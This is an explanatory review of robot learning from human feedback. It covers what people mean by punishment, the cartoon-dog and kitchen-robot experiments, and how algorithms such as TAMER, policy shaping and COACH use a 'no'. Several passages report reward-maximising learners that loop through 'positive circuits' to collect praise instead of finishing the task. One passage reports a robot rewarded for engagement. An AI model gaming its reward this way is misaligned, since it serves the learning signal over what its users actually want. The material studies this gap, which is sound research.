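# Robot learning from human feedback under punishment, nuisance interactions and changing objectives

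## How do robots learn from people, and what makes some situations hard?

Robot learning from human feedback is a branch of robotics and machine learning that deals with robots that change their behaviour in response to what people do and say to them. A person may praise the robot, scold it, show it a movement, push its arm or stop it. Robots learn from people because programmers cannot foresee every setting a robot will work in, and often cannot write down what they want it to do. *A Review of Communicating Robot Learning during Human-Robot Interaction* (Habibian, Alvarez Valdivia and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of driving, where safe behaviour is hard to put into equations, and an aggressive driver and a defensive one would want different equations anyway.

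### The vocabulary of reinforcement learning

Much of this work uses reinforcement learning, in which a machine learns by trial and error to collect as much of a numerical reward as it can. For example, an owner might teach a one-armed household robot to carry cups from the kitchen table to a shelf. The *state* is the robot's situation at one moment, including where the arm and cups are and whether the gripper is closed. An *action* is something the robot can do next, such as opening the gripper or moving the arm two centimetres to the left. The *policy* is the rule the robot uses to choose an action in each state. After each action, the robot receives a *reward*, which is a single number. We assume for now that the reward is 1 when a cup arrives on the shelf and 0 otherwise.

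The robot tries to maximise the *return*, which is the sum of future rewards with later ones weighted less:

$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \dots$$

Here $R_{t+1}$ is the reward that follows the action at step $t$, and $\gamma$ is the *discount factor*, a number from 0 to 1. If the cup reaches the shelf with the fifth action from now, the return is $0.9^4$, about 0.66, when $\gamma$ is 0.9. It is about 0.06 when $\gamma$ is 0.5, and 0 when $\gamma$ is 0, because then only the next reward counts. Researchers call a robot with $\gamma = 0$ myopic. The length of a step matters too, because discounting applies at every step. *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (Knox and Stone, 2014) mentions a system with a high discount factor, 0.99, but steps of only five milliseconds, so a reward one second away counted for only about 13% of its full value.

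The *value* of a state, $V(s)$, is the return the robot can expect from there if it keeps to its current policy. The value of an action, $Q(s,a)$, is the return it can expect if it takes that action first and follows the policy afterwards. The difference is the *advantage*:

$$A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$$

Say the robot is holding a cup in front of the shelf. Setting it down brings a return of 1, while carrying it back to the table brings 0.6 on average, since the cup will take a while to get back to the shelf. If the current policy does each half the time, the state is worth 0.8, and setting the cup down has an advantage of 0.2. Once the robot has learned to set the cup down every time, the state is worth 1 and the advantage of setting it down is zero.

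An *episodic* task has an end. Carrying one cup, for example, ends when the cup stands on the shelf (a goal state) or lies in pieces on the floor (a failure state). The robot then starts afresh, and its earlier behaviour doesn't affect later rewards. A *continuing* task, such as keeping the table clear all day, has no such break, so any reward may depend partly on anything the robot did before. A designer can often frame the same job either way. This choice matters because a robot that finishes an episode gives up any reward it could have kept collecting in that episode.

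Algorithms also differ in whose behaviour they can learn from. An *on-policy* algorithm learns from what the robot does under its current policy, so its recordings become less useful as the policy changes. An *off-policy* algorithm can learn from any recorded behaviour, including the robot's earlier attempts and movements made while a person was holding its arm, so it needs less new data. However, the recorded actions occur at different rates than they would under the current policy. The algorithm must correct for this, for instance by giving more weight to sequences that are more likely under the current policy, and its estimates tend to be noisier and take longer to settle.

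### What people give a robot to learn from

*Human-Interactive Robot Learning* (Baraka, Idrees and colleagues, 2025) sorts teaching signals into evaluations, rankings, demonstrations and corrections. Interventions should be a separate category because they change what happens during the task as well as what the robot learns from it.

A *judgement* is a verdict on what the robot did, such as "good", a thumbs-down or a key press. When the learner receives it as a number, it is called *human reward*, a term that Knox and Stone use for both positive and negative numbers. A negative judgement is a *punishment*, however the algorithm uses it. Judgements take the owner very little effort, but they also carry little information. If the owner says "bad" as the cup touches the shelf, the robot has evidence that something was wrong, but it can't tell from the word whether the problem was the shelf,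 the speed or the grip, or what to do instead. People also take time to react, so TAMER, a framework for learning from human reward that Knox and Stone introduced in 2009, spreads each signal over several recent actions. Algorithms also differ in how they interpret the number. Baraka and colleagues note that some use it as a reward, some as a target to predict, and some as a rough measure of the action's advantage.

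Habibian and colleagues point out that people find it difficult to score motions consistently on a fixed scale, so some researchers show two motions and ask which is better. Such a *comparison* tells the robot which motion is better but not by how much, and the better one may still be terrible. Baraka and colleagues describe the wearer of an exoskeleton, a motorised frame for the legs, who has to choose between two uncomfortable gaits. If the motions stop before the cup reaches the shelf, the owner may also be judging how each would have ended, and the robot cannot tell this from the answer.

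In a *demonstration* the owner performs the task, by guiding the arm, by steering it with a joystick or by moving the cups in front of a camera. The simplest way to learn from the recording is behaviour cloning. Losey, in *Towards Robots that Learn from Humans*, writes its loss, the quantity that training makes as small as possible, as

$$L(\theta) = \sum_{(x,u)\in D} \lVert u - \pi_\theta(x) \rVert^2$$

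$D$ is the set of recorded pairs of a state $x$ and the teacher's action $u$, and $\pi_\theta(x)$ is the action that the robot's policy, with adjustable parameters $\theta$, chooses in that state. The sum covers only recorded states, so if the owner never handled a cup lying on its side, the loss doesn't measure what the robot would do with one. Small errors can carry the robot into such unrecorded states. The recording also leaves out the reasons for movements, so the robot cannot tell whether the owner's hand went around the kettle as a precaution or out of habit.

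A *correction* shows the robot how to change a motion it has already attempted. In *Reinforcement Learning with Human Advice*, Najar and Chetouani (2020) distinguish corrections from evaluations because a correction implies that the action was wrong and also supplies the right one. Researchers disagree about how much information a correction gives the robot. *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (2026) describes earlier work that treated corrections as partial demonstrations, and other work that treated them as evidence that the new motion is better than nearby alternatives. Other researchers drew conclusions from when people stepped in and when they did not.

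A push can also be more deliberate in one direction than in another. If the owner always lifts the arm to the same height but shoves it sideways by a different amount each time, the height is probably what the owner means to teach. *BEE* (2026) builds on this idea to train vision-language-action models, neural networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. Its algorithm predicts how a person would correct each proposed movement and how consistent the correction would be in each dimension. It then keeps the policy close to the human's corrections in dimensions where they are consistent and gives it more freedom where they vary. In a small set of tests, with three physical tasks and one simulated task, the method succeeded 91.2% of the time on average, compared with 57.5% and 42.1% for two other methods with the same amount of data from live training.

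An *intervention* is a person stopping the robot or taking over its controls while it acts. *EXPO-FT* (2026) illustrates current practice. The robot's network proposes a short sequence of actions, and a human operator can replace any part of it with their own actions, which the robot then performs. A takeover includes a small demonstration and is often also a correction, so the categories overlap. A stop without a takeover provides neither, so the robot can infer only that somebody objected at about that moment, perhaps to something it had done several steps earlier or was about to do.

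The operator's actions may also be poor. Humanoid robots have bodies and hands that are hard to steer remotely, and *ROVE* (2026) reports that a robot that copies human rescues can pick up hesitation and mistakes.

Even a person's silence is hard for a robot to interpret. *Teaching is a Process* (2026) identifies five clusters among the ways people would intuitively teach a robot: judging, correcting, demonstrating, giving information about the task, and deliberately leaving the robot alone. People would do the last to make the robot more independent or to test whether it has learned. An owner who says nothing as the robot lifts the cup may be content, may be testing the robot, or may have left the room.

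Researchers differ considerably in which of these signals they use. Coroiu, Vogt and colleagues (2026), in *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, screened 199 records and kept 20 studies from 2020 to 2025. In all of them, real people gave feedback to a learning robot, and the experimenters measured effects on both the robot and the people. Seven studies used comparisons and seven used ratings, with two studies in both groups; four used corrections, one used demonstrations, and three combined formats. These counts call for some caution because the review's "corrections" include plain negative marks, which are closer to punishments than to a push on the robot's arm, and demonstrations are rare partly because the review treats imitation as a separate technique. Ten of the 20 studies had fewer than 25 participants.

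Among groups that train robots to handle objects, demonstrations and interventions are much more prominent. *EXPO-FT* starts with demonstrations until the robot succeeds about 40% of the time, then moves to reinforcement learning with an operator standing by. This takes up a lot of the operator's time. *UniIntervene* (2026) uses a trained model for most of the interventions, which cut human interventions by 57% and raised average success by 8.6% compared with the best earlier methods.

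Neither group's experiments closely resemble the case of an owner with a shelf and some cups. *Longitudinal Robot Learning from Demonstration with Care Providers in a Home Environment* (2026) describes a study in which non-experts choose and demonstrate their own household tasks over several visits, but the study's purpose is still to find out where such people get stuck. Losey calls learning from humans an unsolved question after more than 30 years of research.

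### Task objective and learning objective

The owner wants cups on the shelf. This is the *task objective*, which the robot cannot observe. The robot's algorithm instead maximises a *learning objective*, such as the expected sum of future human reward. The distinction comes from Knox and Stone, and most failures in the field involve a gap between the two objectives. The designer chooses the learning objective, while the owner supplies the rewards and judges the result. A robot can therefore do very well on the learning objective but badly on the task objective, and a better optimiser will not fix that.

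Knox and Stone give the example of a trainer who wants a robot to come to her. She rewards every action that fits this aim and withholds reward for the rest. A person would understand what she wants. But in some settings, a robot that maximises the sum of the future rewards she gives will get more by repeating a loop of actions, which researchers call a positive circuit, than by reaching her.

The reward need not be a person's judgement. Habibian and colleagues describe an experiment in a public setting that rewarded a robot for the time people spent near it. The robot's behaviour increased engagement. But the same amount of time earns the same reward whether a visitor stays out of delight or because the robot is in the way, so the reward doesn't closely match the goal of a designer who wants to delight visitors.

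The gap also exists without rewards. In behaviour cloning, the learning objective is to match the owner's movements closely, but a robot can match them almost perfectly and still let go of the cup a centimetre short of the shelf.

### Four hard situations

Suppose a robot lifts a cup by the rim and its owner shouts "No!" An algorithm can treat the shout as a reward of −1 and add it to the rewards the robot expects later. If praise worth 2 usually follows three steps later, then with a discount factor of 0.9 the return is −1 + 0.729 × 2, or about 0.46. A robot that knows no other grip, and earns nothing by standing still, will therefore keep lifting cups by the rim. An algorithm that treats the shout as a measure of the grip's advantage would make that grip less likely, regardless of any later praise. The owner may have meant neither and only wanted the arm to stop. Experiments on people are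 needed to find out what teachers intend by punishment.

Without the programmed reward for a cup on the shelf, the owner's voice is the robot's only source of reward. Knox and Stone study this case. The robot no longer has an independent signal to check her feedback against. If she praises a chipped cup because she hasn't seen the chip, nothing corrects the praise. If she goes out to the garden, the rewards stop even though there are still cups on the table.

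The owner may also knock the arm downwards with her elbow by accident while reaching for the kettle. A force sensor may give much the same reading as it would for a deliberate push, and a robot that mistakes the bump for a correction will carry cups lower from then on. A *nuisance interaction* is contact between person and robot that either provides no information about the task, such as this bump, a child's prank or a mistaken key press, or burdens the person. The robot can therefore cause one too, for example by stopping at every cup to ask whether this is the right shelf.

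A robot's questions can help the person teaching it, so they are not inherently a nuisance. *EgoAsk* (Hu, Zuo and Calero, 2026) studied 18 people who taught a household robot about personal belongings. Participants reported that keeping track of what the robot didn't know was less of a burden when the robot took the initiative and asked.

Finally, the owner changes her mind. Half the cups are on the upper shelf when she decides that they belong on the lower one, and the robot is in the middle of a *run*, one continuous stretch of acting and learning. All the praise it has received favours the upper shelf. Her first "no" might mean that the shelf has changed, or only that this cup landed crooked. Teachers also get tired and frustrated, as Baraka and colleagues point out, so their feedback can change even when the objective hasn't. Their list of desirable properties for a learning robot includes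 settling on an acceptable behaviour when the teaching stays the same and adapting when it changes, but the robot can't tell from one "no" which case it is in.

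## What do people mean when they punish a robot?

An owner who shouts "No!" at her robot may intend the shout as a penalty, hoping the robot will avoid the action to avoid being shouted at again. Or she may be telling the robot that the action was wrong and trusting it to work out what she wants. Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019), in *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, call the first reinforcement and the second communication. Their example is Alex, a two-year-old whose parents give him candy for using the toilet. If the candy works as reinforcement, Alex learns that using the toilet is a good way to get candy. If it works as communication, he infers from the candy that using the toilet must be right.

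Alex uses the toilet either way, so his behaviour doesn't reveal which kind of learner he is until something changes, such as the candy ending. *Social is special* (Ho, MacGlashan and colleagues, 2017) describes a student, Allen, whose mentor praises him for short, clear sentences. After Allen graduates, the mentor stops reading his work, but Allen keeps writing that way. Someone who only wanted the praise would stop, much as a forager abandons a path that no longer leads to honey. Allen took the praise as information about good writing, which is still useful after the praise ends.

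The 2017 paper argues that social feedback works best on learners like Allen, and it cites research programmes that assumed otherwise and had disappointing results. Psychologists of the 1950s and 1960s tried to explain child-rearing with the principles of animal conditioning, but the field later turned to other approaches. Biologists expected animals to reward and punish each other often, but found few cases. Machines that maximised the rewards people gave them sometimes lost behaviour they had already learned. Each of these failures could have other causes, though, and an argument about how people ought to learn doesn't establish what a teacher means by punishing.

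### Two models of the learner

To test what teachers have in mind, Ho and colleagues wrote down two learners and asked which one people's feedback would successfully teach. After each action the teacher gives feedback $f$, a number from −1 (a harsh punishment) to +1 (a generous reward). The *reward-maximising* learner treats these numbers as quantities to collect. It values an action by the feedback it gets now plus the discounted feedback it could get later if it behaved as profitably as possible:

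$$Q(s_t,a_t) = f_t + \max_{\pi}\, \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\gamma f_{t+1} + \gamma^2 f_{t+2} + \dots \mid s_t, a_t\right]$$

The *action-signalling* learner treats the same numbers as evidence about the teacher's target policy, $\pi^*$, which is the behaviour she wants. It starts with a belief $P(\pi^*)$ about how likely each possible target is, and updates it by Bayes' rule after a history $h_t$ of states, actions and feedback:

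$$P(\pi^* \mid h_t) \;\propto\; P(\pi^*) \prod_{i=0}^{t} P(f_i \mid s_i, a_i, \pi^*)$$

The term $P(f_i \mid s_i, a_i, \pi^*)$ is the probability that the teacher would give that feedback if the target $\pi^*$ were what she wanted. At a minimum, it makes reward likely for actions that match the target and punishment likely for actions that don't. For each action, the learner adds up the probabilities of all the targets under which that action is correct, then takes the action with the highest total.

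Suppose the cup-carrying robot initially assigns equal probability to the upper and lower shelves being the right one, and its model of the owner gives a 90% chance of "no" after a wrong action and a 10% chance after a right one. It puts a cup on the upper shelf and hears "no". Its estimate of the probability that the owner wants the lower shelf rises from 0.5 to 0.9, and a second "no" in the same place raises it to about 0.99. If she then praises the robot for opening its gripper gently, which is right whichever shelf she prefers, the estimate doesn't change, whereas a reward maximiser would count the praise against the two punishments.

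### The dog and the garden path

The two learners behave identically in a task with only one step, such as pressing a lever once. Ho and colleagues therefore designed a task with several steps in which the learner can return to the start. A cartoon dog starts at the bottom left of a three-by-three grid. It should take four moves, up the left side and along the top, to reach a house in the top right corner, and stay out of the four garden tiles at the bottom right.

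A teacher who marks each move as right or wrong will praise the dog for every step along the path, scold it for walking in the garden, and probably praise it for leaving the garden. Suppose the dog goes up twice and right once, then down through two garden tiles and left, back to where it started. It has been praised four times and scolded twice. If praise is worth 0.5 and a scolding is worth −0.5, each lap earns a total reward of 1. A sufficiently far-sighted reward maximiser will keep repeating this positive circuit instead of entering the house. A teacher who expected such a learner would avoid creating the circuit, either by saving her rewards for the house or by punishing the detour more heavily. She doesn't need to do this for an action-signalling learner, because it takes each praise only as a sign that the step was right.

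Ho and colleagues recruited their teachers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. In the first experiment, 39 people judged all 24 possible moves, each made by a different dog, on a sliding scale that ran from a mild electric shock to a few treats, with scolding, doing nothing and praise in between. Afterwards they said which sequences of punishments and rewards a dog would like better than nothing. Their answers implied that 36 of the 39 had created at least one circuit that a dog would find worthwhile. The six-step lap earned an average of 1.20.

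Because people might use a shock as an incentive but a scolding as a message, the researchers repeated the experiment with 80 more people. Half could use only physical feedback (shock, tap, rub, biscuit) and half only verbal feedback (two strengths of scolding and two of praise). In the physical group, 36 of 40 people created circuits, as did 35 of 40 in the verbal group, so people evidently used the shock in much the same way as the scolding.

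The researchers grouped the original 39 participants by their patterns of feedback. Fifteen marked moves as right or wrong. Another 16 judged the tile instead of the move. They rewarded any step onto the path, even one away from the house, and punished steps into the garden. Neither model had predicted this pattern. These participants may have been teaching "stay on the path" first, with the house to follow later. The remaining eight fell into smaller groups. *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2015), an earlier analysis of the same data, found only one person whose feedback suited a learner that maximises reward.

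In a second set of experiments, teachers trained one dog over several "game days". The dog's improvement was programmed in advance, but the teachers believed they were causing it. Of 37 people, 24 still gave a net reward for the full lap on the eighth day, after two days of perfect behaviour, and the average was 0.67. When 41 other people saw seven perfect days before the lap, the average fell to 0.19, which was not significantly different from zero. They still rewarded the intermediate steps, but less than before.

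This fading fits both accounts. It resembles how a good animal trainer weans a dog off treats, and a simple version of the communicative account doesn't easily explain it. But someone who is sending messages also has less reason to repeat them once the learner has understood.

### Did teachers change course when the dog began to loop?

In the third set of experiments, the learners actually learned from feedback. Ho and colleagues ran three versions with 180 people each, and each person trained one of six learning algorithms over ten days of up to ten steps each. Four of the algorithms maximised reward. Two of these learned by trial and error how much feedback followed each action, while the other two were given the layout of the grid and could plan a route to the rewards. In each pair, one algorithm started with high estimates of the reward in places it hadn't tried, and the other started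 with neutral estimates.

The other two algorithms were action-signalling learners with different starting beliefs. One initially gave equal probability to all 2,592 possible policies ($2^3 \times 3^4 \times 4$, because three corner tiles offer two moves each, four edge tiles offer three each and the centre offers four, while no choice is needed at the house). The other was limited to the 398 policies that would make sense if each tile were good, bad or neutral.

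People taught both action-signalling learners to walk to the house. The reward maximisers learned to stay on the path, but they tended to wander along it collecting praise and often never entered the house. The pattern held when the dog stopped making random moves, and when the learner was a four-year-old boy who had to reach the bathroom without crossing a white carpet. Planners, which are better at finding rewards, were generally harder to teach than learners that relied on trial and error.

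Their teachers did not respond by cutting the rewards for intermediate steps. In the first version, the rewards for those steps did not differ detectably between the two kinds of learner, and planners received slightly more than trial-and-error learners. In the second, people gave reward maximisers somewhat more for the later steps on the path. The third showed no detectable difference. Yet simulated teachers taught all six learners, including the two that interpreted feedback as a message, by mildly punishing backward steps and detours and giving a reward only for entering the house.

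These results are strong evidence against the idea that people design incentives for a learner that plans ahead, but weaker evidence that people mean to communicate. If a teacher believes that a dog simply repeats whatever has just earned it a treat, rewarding each correct step is a sensible use of reinforcement. The 2015 paper acknowledges that the two models coincide for a learner that ignores future feedback. This is the best argument for the reinforcement interpretation, and the experiments don't fully rule it out. Of the 39 teachers, 35 thought a dog would rather have two scoldings followed by four praises than nothing at all, so they believed that later praise could outweigh earlier punishment. But they could believe that without expecting a dog to plan its route around future praise.

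Another possible explanation is that teachers intend their feedback as an incentive but design it badly. Ho and colleagues note that even people who understand reinforcement learning often create positive circuits by accident. The third set of experiments provides partial evidence against this explanation, because the teachers could watch the dog loop and believed that a bonus depended on its final performance. Still, they had at most 100 steps to notice that their praise was causing the loop. Better evidence that teachers use feedback to communicate would have to come from a task in which they don't need to foresee a loop.

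### Punishments that cost nothing

One way to get such evidence is to study punishments that do no harm. If punishment works as an incentive, these should have little effect. In *Punishment is Organized around Principles of Communicative Inference*, Sarin, Ho and colleagues (2021) found that people expect harmless punishments that carry a message to work as well as harmful ones. The 2020 abstract of this research, *Punishment*, summarises three further experiments. In some situations people systematically preferred the harmless punishment. They readily looked for the message in a punishment, and they expected the recipient to learn more when the message was easier to infer.

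This avoids the problem with the dogs, since nobody has to anticipate a circuit. But it concerns what people expect of punishment between humans, and a punishment that takes nothing from the wrongdoer could still be unpleasant if it implies disapproval. The communicative account also helps explain why people sometimes punish mildly, since a mild punishment can still convey the message. Szanton, Martin and colleagues (2024) observe that the cost-benefit view requires punishment to be sufficiently severe, but a severe punishment for an ambiguous offence may seem disproportionate and unfair.

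The recipient's response to the message also matters. Ho and colleagues cite experiments in which people who punished someone for wronging them felt satisfied only if the wrongdoer showed that they understood why they were being punished. Those experiments involved no robots, but an owner might similarly want a robot to acknowledge the punishment as well as change its grip.

What a punishment communicates also depends on who gives it. Researchers at MIT asked people to imagine an authority punishing someone in an unfamiliar society, and to rate the wrongness of the act along with the authority's selfishness, bias and concern for justice. *Learning from punishment* reports that people's initial beliefs affected how much their ratings changed after they saw the punishment. The accompanying paper, *What people learn from punishment*, argues that observers always judge the punisher as well as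 the act. By contrast, the Bayesian learner above assumes that every "no" comes from someone who knows the task and wants to teach it.

The communicative account still has to rely partly on reinforcement, as Ho and colleagues admit. If rewards and punishments were arbitrary signals, a shock could just as well mean "correct" and a biscuit "wrong", which hardly anyone would find natural. A shock is presumably a good sign of error because it is unpleasant, and in many settings teachers may use it both to penalize an action and to communicate that it was wrong.

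### How people taught a kitchen robot

The best-known observations of people rewarding a robot predate these experiments. Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal, in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers* (2006), asked 18 people to teach Sophie, a simulated robot in a video game, to bake a cake. Sophie could turn between a shelf, a table and an oven, and could pick up, put down or use objects such as eggs, a bowl and a tray. The kitchen had about 10,000 possible states. Sophie learned by Q-learning, a standard trial-and-error method that estimates the value of each action, with a discount factor of 0.75. The teacher could use the mouse at any time to send a reward between −1 and 1, and could attach it to a particular object.

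The instructions described these rewards as feedback, but many people used them to tell Sophie what to do next. Eight of the 18 teachers gave fewer than half of their object rewards to the object she had just used. The clearest sign was that 15 teachers praised the bowl or tray when it stood empty on the shelf in front of her. She had done nothing useful with it yet, so the praise could only be a suggestion to pick it up. The algorithm could not interpret the suggestion and applied the reward to the current situation, so a teacher who meant "take the bowl" rewarded Sophie for standing in front of the shelf.

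In a second paper with the same main title, Thomaz and Breazeal (2006) modified Sophie to accept guidance. A second group of users then taught her, and her learning improved significantly on several measures.

The teachers also favoured praise. On average, 69.8% of a teacher's rewards were positive. Most teachers gave more praise than punishment even in the first quarter of training, well before Sophie was behaving correctly, so her improvement alone does not explain the imbalance. This is a problem for the strict action-signalling model, because a teacher who only marked actions as right or wrong would have given mostly punishment early on.

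Some teachers said they thought Sophie would learn better from positive feedback, and Thomaz and colleagues suggest that people were trying to encourage her. They also suggest that people may have concluded Sophie was ignoring punishment, because she didn't visibly react to it. The 39 people who judged isolated moves by cartoon dogs showed no bias towards positive feedback, with an average of −0.03. They had no continuing relationship with any one dog, which fits the idea that people give praise partly to encourage a pupil to continue.

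The kitchen study also provides the most practical argument for treating human reward as reinforcement. Seventeen of the 18 people taught Sophie to bake the cake, although she was an ordinary reward maximiser and they were using her reward signal for hints and encouragement. It probably helped that disasters, such as putting the eggs in the oven, ended the attempt and brought a built-in punishment, that Sophie's discount factor was moderate, and that people could train her for as long as they liked. So reward maximisers can learn from real people in favourable conditions, even when people mean something else by the reward.

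The study is also not a neutral test of the two hypotheses, because its instructions described each reward as a "message" that Sophie would see, which is already part of the communicative account.

### When people can do something other than punish

Sophie's teachers could only send rewards, and most of the dogs' teachers had similarly few options. *Teaching is a Process* (2026) gave its 34 participants no controls and asked how they would help a robot learn. They watched six videos of simulated robots at early, middle and late stages of learning. One robot was a cleaner crossing a room full of vases, and the other was an arm pushing a box of medication towards a patient. Participants answered in their own words after each video, giving 204 answers in total.

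The researchers organise the answers into a framework called TOSS, for triggers, objectives, signals and strategies. A trigger is the behaviour that makes somebody want to step in. People judged whether it was good or bad and whether it was a pattern or a one-off, and they compared it with either the robot's earlier attempts or the demands of the task. The objective is what they hope to change, such as the robot's precision, the result it achieves or what it knows about the room. The signal is how they would try to change it, and a judgement such as punishment is one of the five kinds the researchers found.

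The strategy is the teacher's broader approach. Some people wanted to coach the robot through the task. Others wanted to redesign the robot, for example by adding a sensor or a better gripper, or to make the task easier by removing some of the vases. A few preferred to let the robot explore, or to stand back because it had already mastered the task.

The framework suggests that punishment would be a strange choice for a robot that wanders aimlessly. Its teacher may conclude that it doesn't know the goal, and a series of punishments would be a slow way to convey the goal. *Teaching is a Process* proposes that such behaviour calls for information or a demonstration, while imprecise behaviour from a robot that roughly knows what to do calls for judgements or corrections. This is the researchers' interpretation of the answers, and they didn't test it as a prediction. If they are right, a person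 with only a punishment button may press it to mean "you don't know where the exit is", a message that neither of Ho and colleagues' learners could recover directly.

Some participants did think in terms of incentives, and one proposed "offering clearer rewards and penalties". They had read a short introduction to robot learning beforehand, which may have suggested the idea. More importantly, no participant actually taught a robot, so the answers show what people imagine doing. The researchers chose this design because people who interact with a robot start adapting to its flaws, and they wanted to see what teachers would do without that pressure. One investigator did the main coding of the answers.

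### From cartoon dogs to physical robots

Ho and colleagues described the learners to people as dogs, never as robots. They chose dogs, according to the 2015 paper, because people know dogs well and are unlikely to credit them with sophisticated thought. That makes it more striking that people seemed to be trying to communicate with them. It is hard to say whether people would credit a household robot with more understanding or less, and it may depend on whether the robot talks.

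The communicative reading may hold at least as well for robots, because a robot has no obvious dislike of being told off, whereas a dog plausibly dislikes a shock and wants a biscuit. An owner who means her "No!" as a penalty therefore has to believe that the robot is built to avoid it. People who know how reinforcement learning works might believe that, and Ho and colleagues leave open whether people would teach purely by incentive in some settings.

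The dog results are harder to generalise, though, because the experimental interface also encouraged people to respond to every step. The dog moved one tile, then waited while the teacher chose a response. A physical robot arm keeps moving, and its owner may shout late, or not at all because she is looking elsewhere.

People may also punish a robot for what it seems about to do. *Learning From Feedback on Actions Past and Intended* (2012) points out that they scold children and dogs this way, before any harm is done. The researchers were teaching Nexi, a humanoid robot on wheels, to navigate around people. They redesigned Knox and Stone's TAMER framework so that feedback could refer to an intended action as well as a past one. A robot could then learn to avoid an accident without having one first. If a robot treats all punishment as feedback on past actions, it may attribute the punishment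 to the harmless movement it made just before.

The finding that teachers keep rewarding a looping learner is the least likely to carry over unchanged. *Bridging Teacher Expectations and Robot Learning via Coupling Dynamics* (Dallas, Dallas and Louie, 2026) reviewed 20 studies in which people taught robots. Teachers relied mainly on what they could see to judge whether a robot was learning. In several studies the robot followed a script and learned nothing, but people still exaggerated their movements, changed their demonstrations or adjusted their timing because of its gaze and apparent responsiveness. People in these studies often taught by demonstration rather than punishment, and their adaptations didn't always help.

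Sophie's teachers adapted too. Many stopped attaching rewards to objects once they saw it made no difference, and they rewarded her more often as they came to believe she was learning. Teachers of the cartoon dogs had little evidence of the dogs' goals except where the dogs walked. A physical robot that looked to its owner for approval before every lap might reveal its goal much sooner.

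## How should a learning algorithm use a punishment?

When an owner says "No!", her robot's software usually receives it as a single number, −1, whatever she meant. A designer can have the algorithm use that number in four main ways: add it to the robot's other rewards, use it to predict the owner's future judgements, count it as evidence about which action is right, or treat it as an estimate of the action's advantage. *Complex Model Transformations by Reinforcement Learning with Uncertain Human Guidance* (2025) similarly classifies human advice by whether it changes the rewards, the action preferences, the choice of action or the policy itself.

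As an example, a robot can pick up a cup by the rim or by the handle, and so far it has no preference. It grips the rim, and the owner says "no".

### One "no", four calculations

Suppose the −1 is a reward. Q-learning, the method that Sophie the kitchen robot used, updates the value of an action as follows:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\right]$$

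Here $r$ is the reward, $s'$ is the next state, and $\alpha$ is the step size, which sets how far one experience moves the estimate. If every value starts at 0 and $\alpha$ is 1, the rim grip drops to −1 and the handle stays at 0, so a robot that picks the action with the highest value will try the handle next. But the term with $\gamma$ adds later rewards to the estimate, so later praise can outweigh a "no".

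TAMER drops that term. Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, proposed that the robot learn a model $\hat{H}(s,a)$ of the number the teacher would give each action, and then take the action with the highest prediction. In the simplest case, with a separate entry for each action, the update is

$$\hat{H}(s,a) \leftarrow \hat{H}(s,a) + \alpha\left[\,h - \hat{H}(s,a)\right]$$

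where $h$ is the teacher's feedback. The rim grip again falls to −1 and the robot again tries the handle, but praise for later actions can't raise the rim grip's score. Knox and Stone's reasoning is that an attentive teacher has already considered the long-term effects of an action when she judges it, so the robot doesn't need to add them up again.

Policy shaping treats the −1 as a label, "wrong", from a teacher who is sometimes mistaken. In the algorithm Advise, which Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues introduced in *Policy Shaping* (2013), $C$ is the probability that a label is correct, and $\Delta$ is the number of "right" labels an action has received minus the number of "wrong" ones. The probability that the action is right is then

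$$P(\text{right}) = \frac{C^{\Delta}}{C^{\Delta} + (1-C)^{\Delta}}$$

With $C = 0.9$ and $\Delta = -1$, the probability that the rim is a right grip is 0.1. The handle's probability stays at 0.5 if both grips could be right, but rises to 0.9 if exactly one is right, as Griffith and colleagues assume. Advise multiplies these probabilities by the ones the robot has worked out from a programmed reward. Our robot has no experience of such a reward yet, so if it assumes that exactly one grip is right, it would take the rim a tenth of the time.

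COACH, short for convergent actor-critic by humans, changes the policy directly. It comes from MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*. Suppose the robot has a numerical preference $\theta$ for each grip and turns the preferences into probabilities with the softmax formula, $\pi(a) = e^{\theta_a} / \sum_b e^{\theta_b}$. After feedback $f$, COACH changes the preferences by

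$$\Delta\theta = \alpha\, \nabla_\theta \pi(s,a)\, \frac{f}{\pi(s,a)}$$

The gradient $\nabla_\theta \pi(s,a)$ is the direction of change in $\theta$ that makes the action more likely, and a negative $f$ reverses it. Dividing by $\pi(s,a)$ stops common actions from getting larger total changes because they come up more often. With a step size of 1, the "no" lowers the preference for the rim grip from 0 to −0.5 and raises the preference for the handle from 0 to 0.5, so the probability of the rim grip falls from 0.5 to about 0.27.

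A robot that put TAMER's scores of −1 and 0 through the same softmax formula would also get 0.27, so one punishment hardly distinguishes the methods. A second "no" for the rim grip makes the differences clearer. With a step size of 1 and no later rewards, the Q-learner's and TAMER's estimates don't change, because they are already −1. In policy shaping, the chance that the rim grip is right falls to about 0.01, and under COACH the probability of choosing it falls to about 0.08.

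An unrelated method for corrective advice is also called COACH. It uses no reward, and a −1 means "less of that", such as a lower speed. *Continuous Control for High-Dimensional State Spaces* (2019) explains that this method learns both a policy and a way to predict the person's feedback, and uses the predictions to decide how large each change should be.

### Which action did the owner mean?

These calculations assume that the robot knows which action the owner was judging. Knox and Stone report that people can label individual actions when there are several seconds between them, but not when there are several actions per second. For faster tasks, TAMER divides the feedback among recent actions. It starts from a probability distribution $f(x)$ over how long people take to respond, and gives each time step a share of the credit equal to the probability that the person was responding to it:

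$$c_t = \int_{t_{\text{end}}}^{t_{\text{start}}} f(x)\,dx$$

The limits are how many seconds ago the step ended and began. In one of their tasks, Knox and Stone assumed that delays were spread evenly between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds, and the learner acted about every 0.15 seconds. If our robot worked the same way and a "no" arrived just as a step ended, that step would get no blame, since nobody reacts that fast. The step before it would get 0.25 of the blame, and the two before that would get 0.375 each. If one of these three steps was the rim grip, the other two would be blamed as well, even though they were harmless. Further feedback should correct this, as long as the harmless movements also occur without the rim grip.

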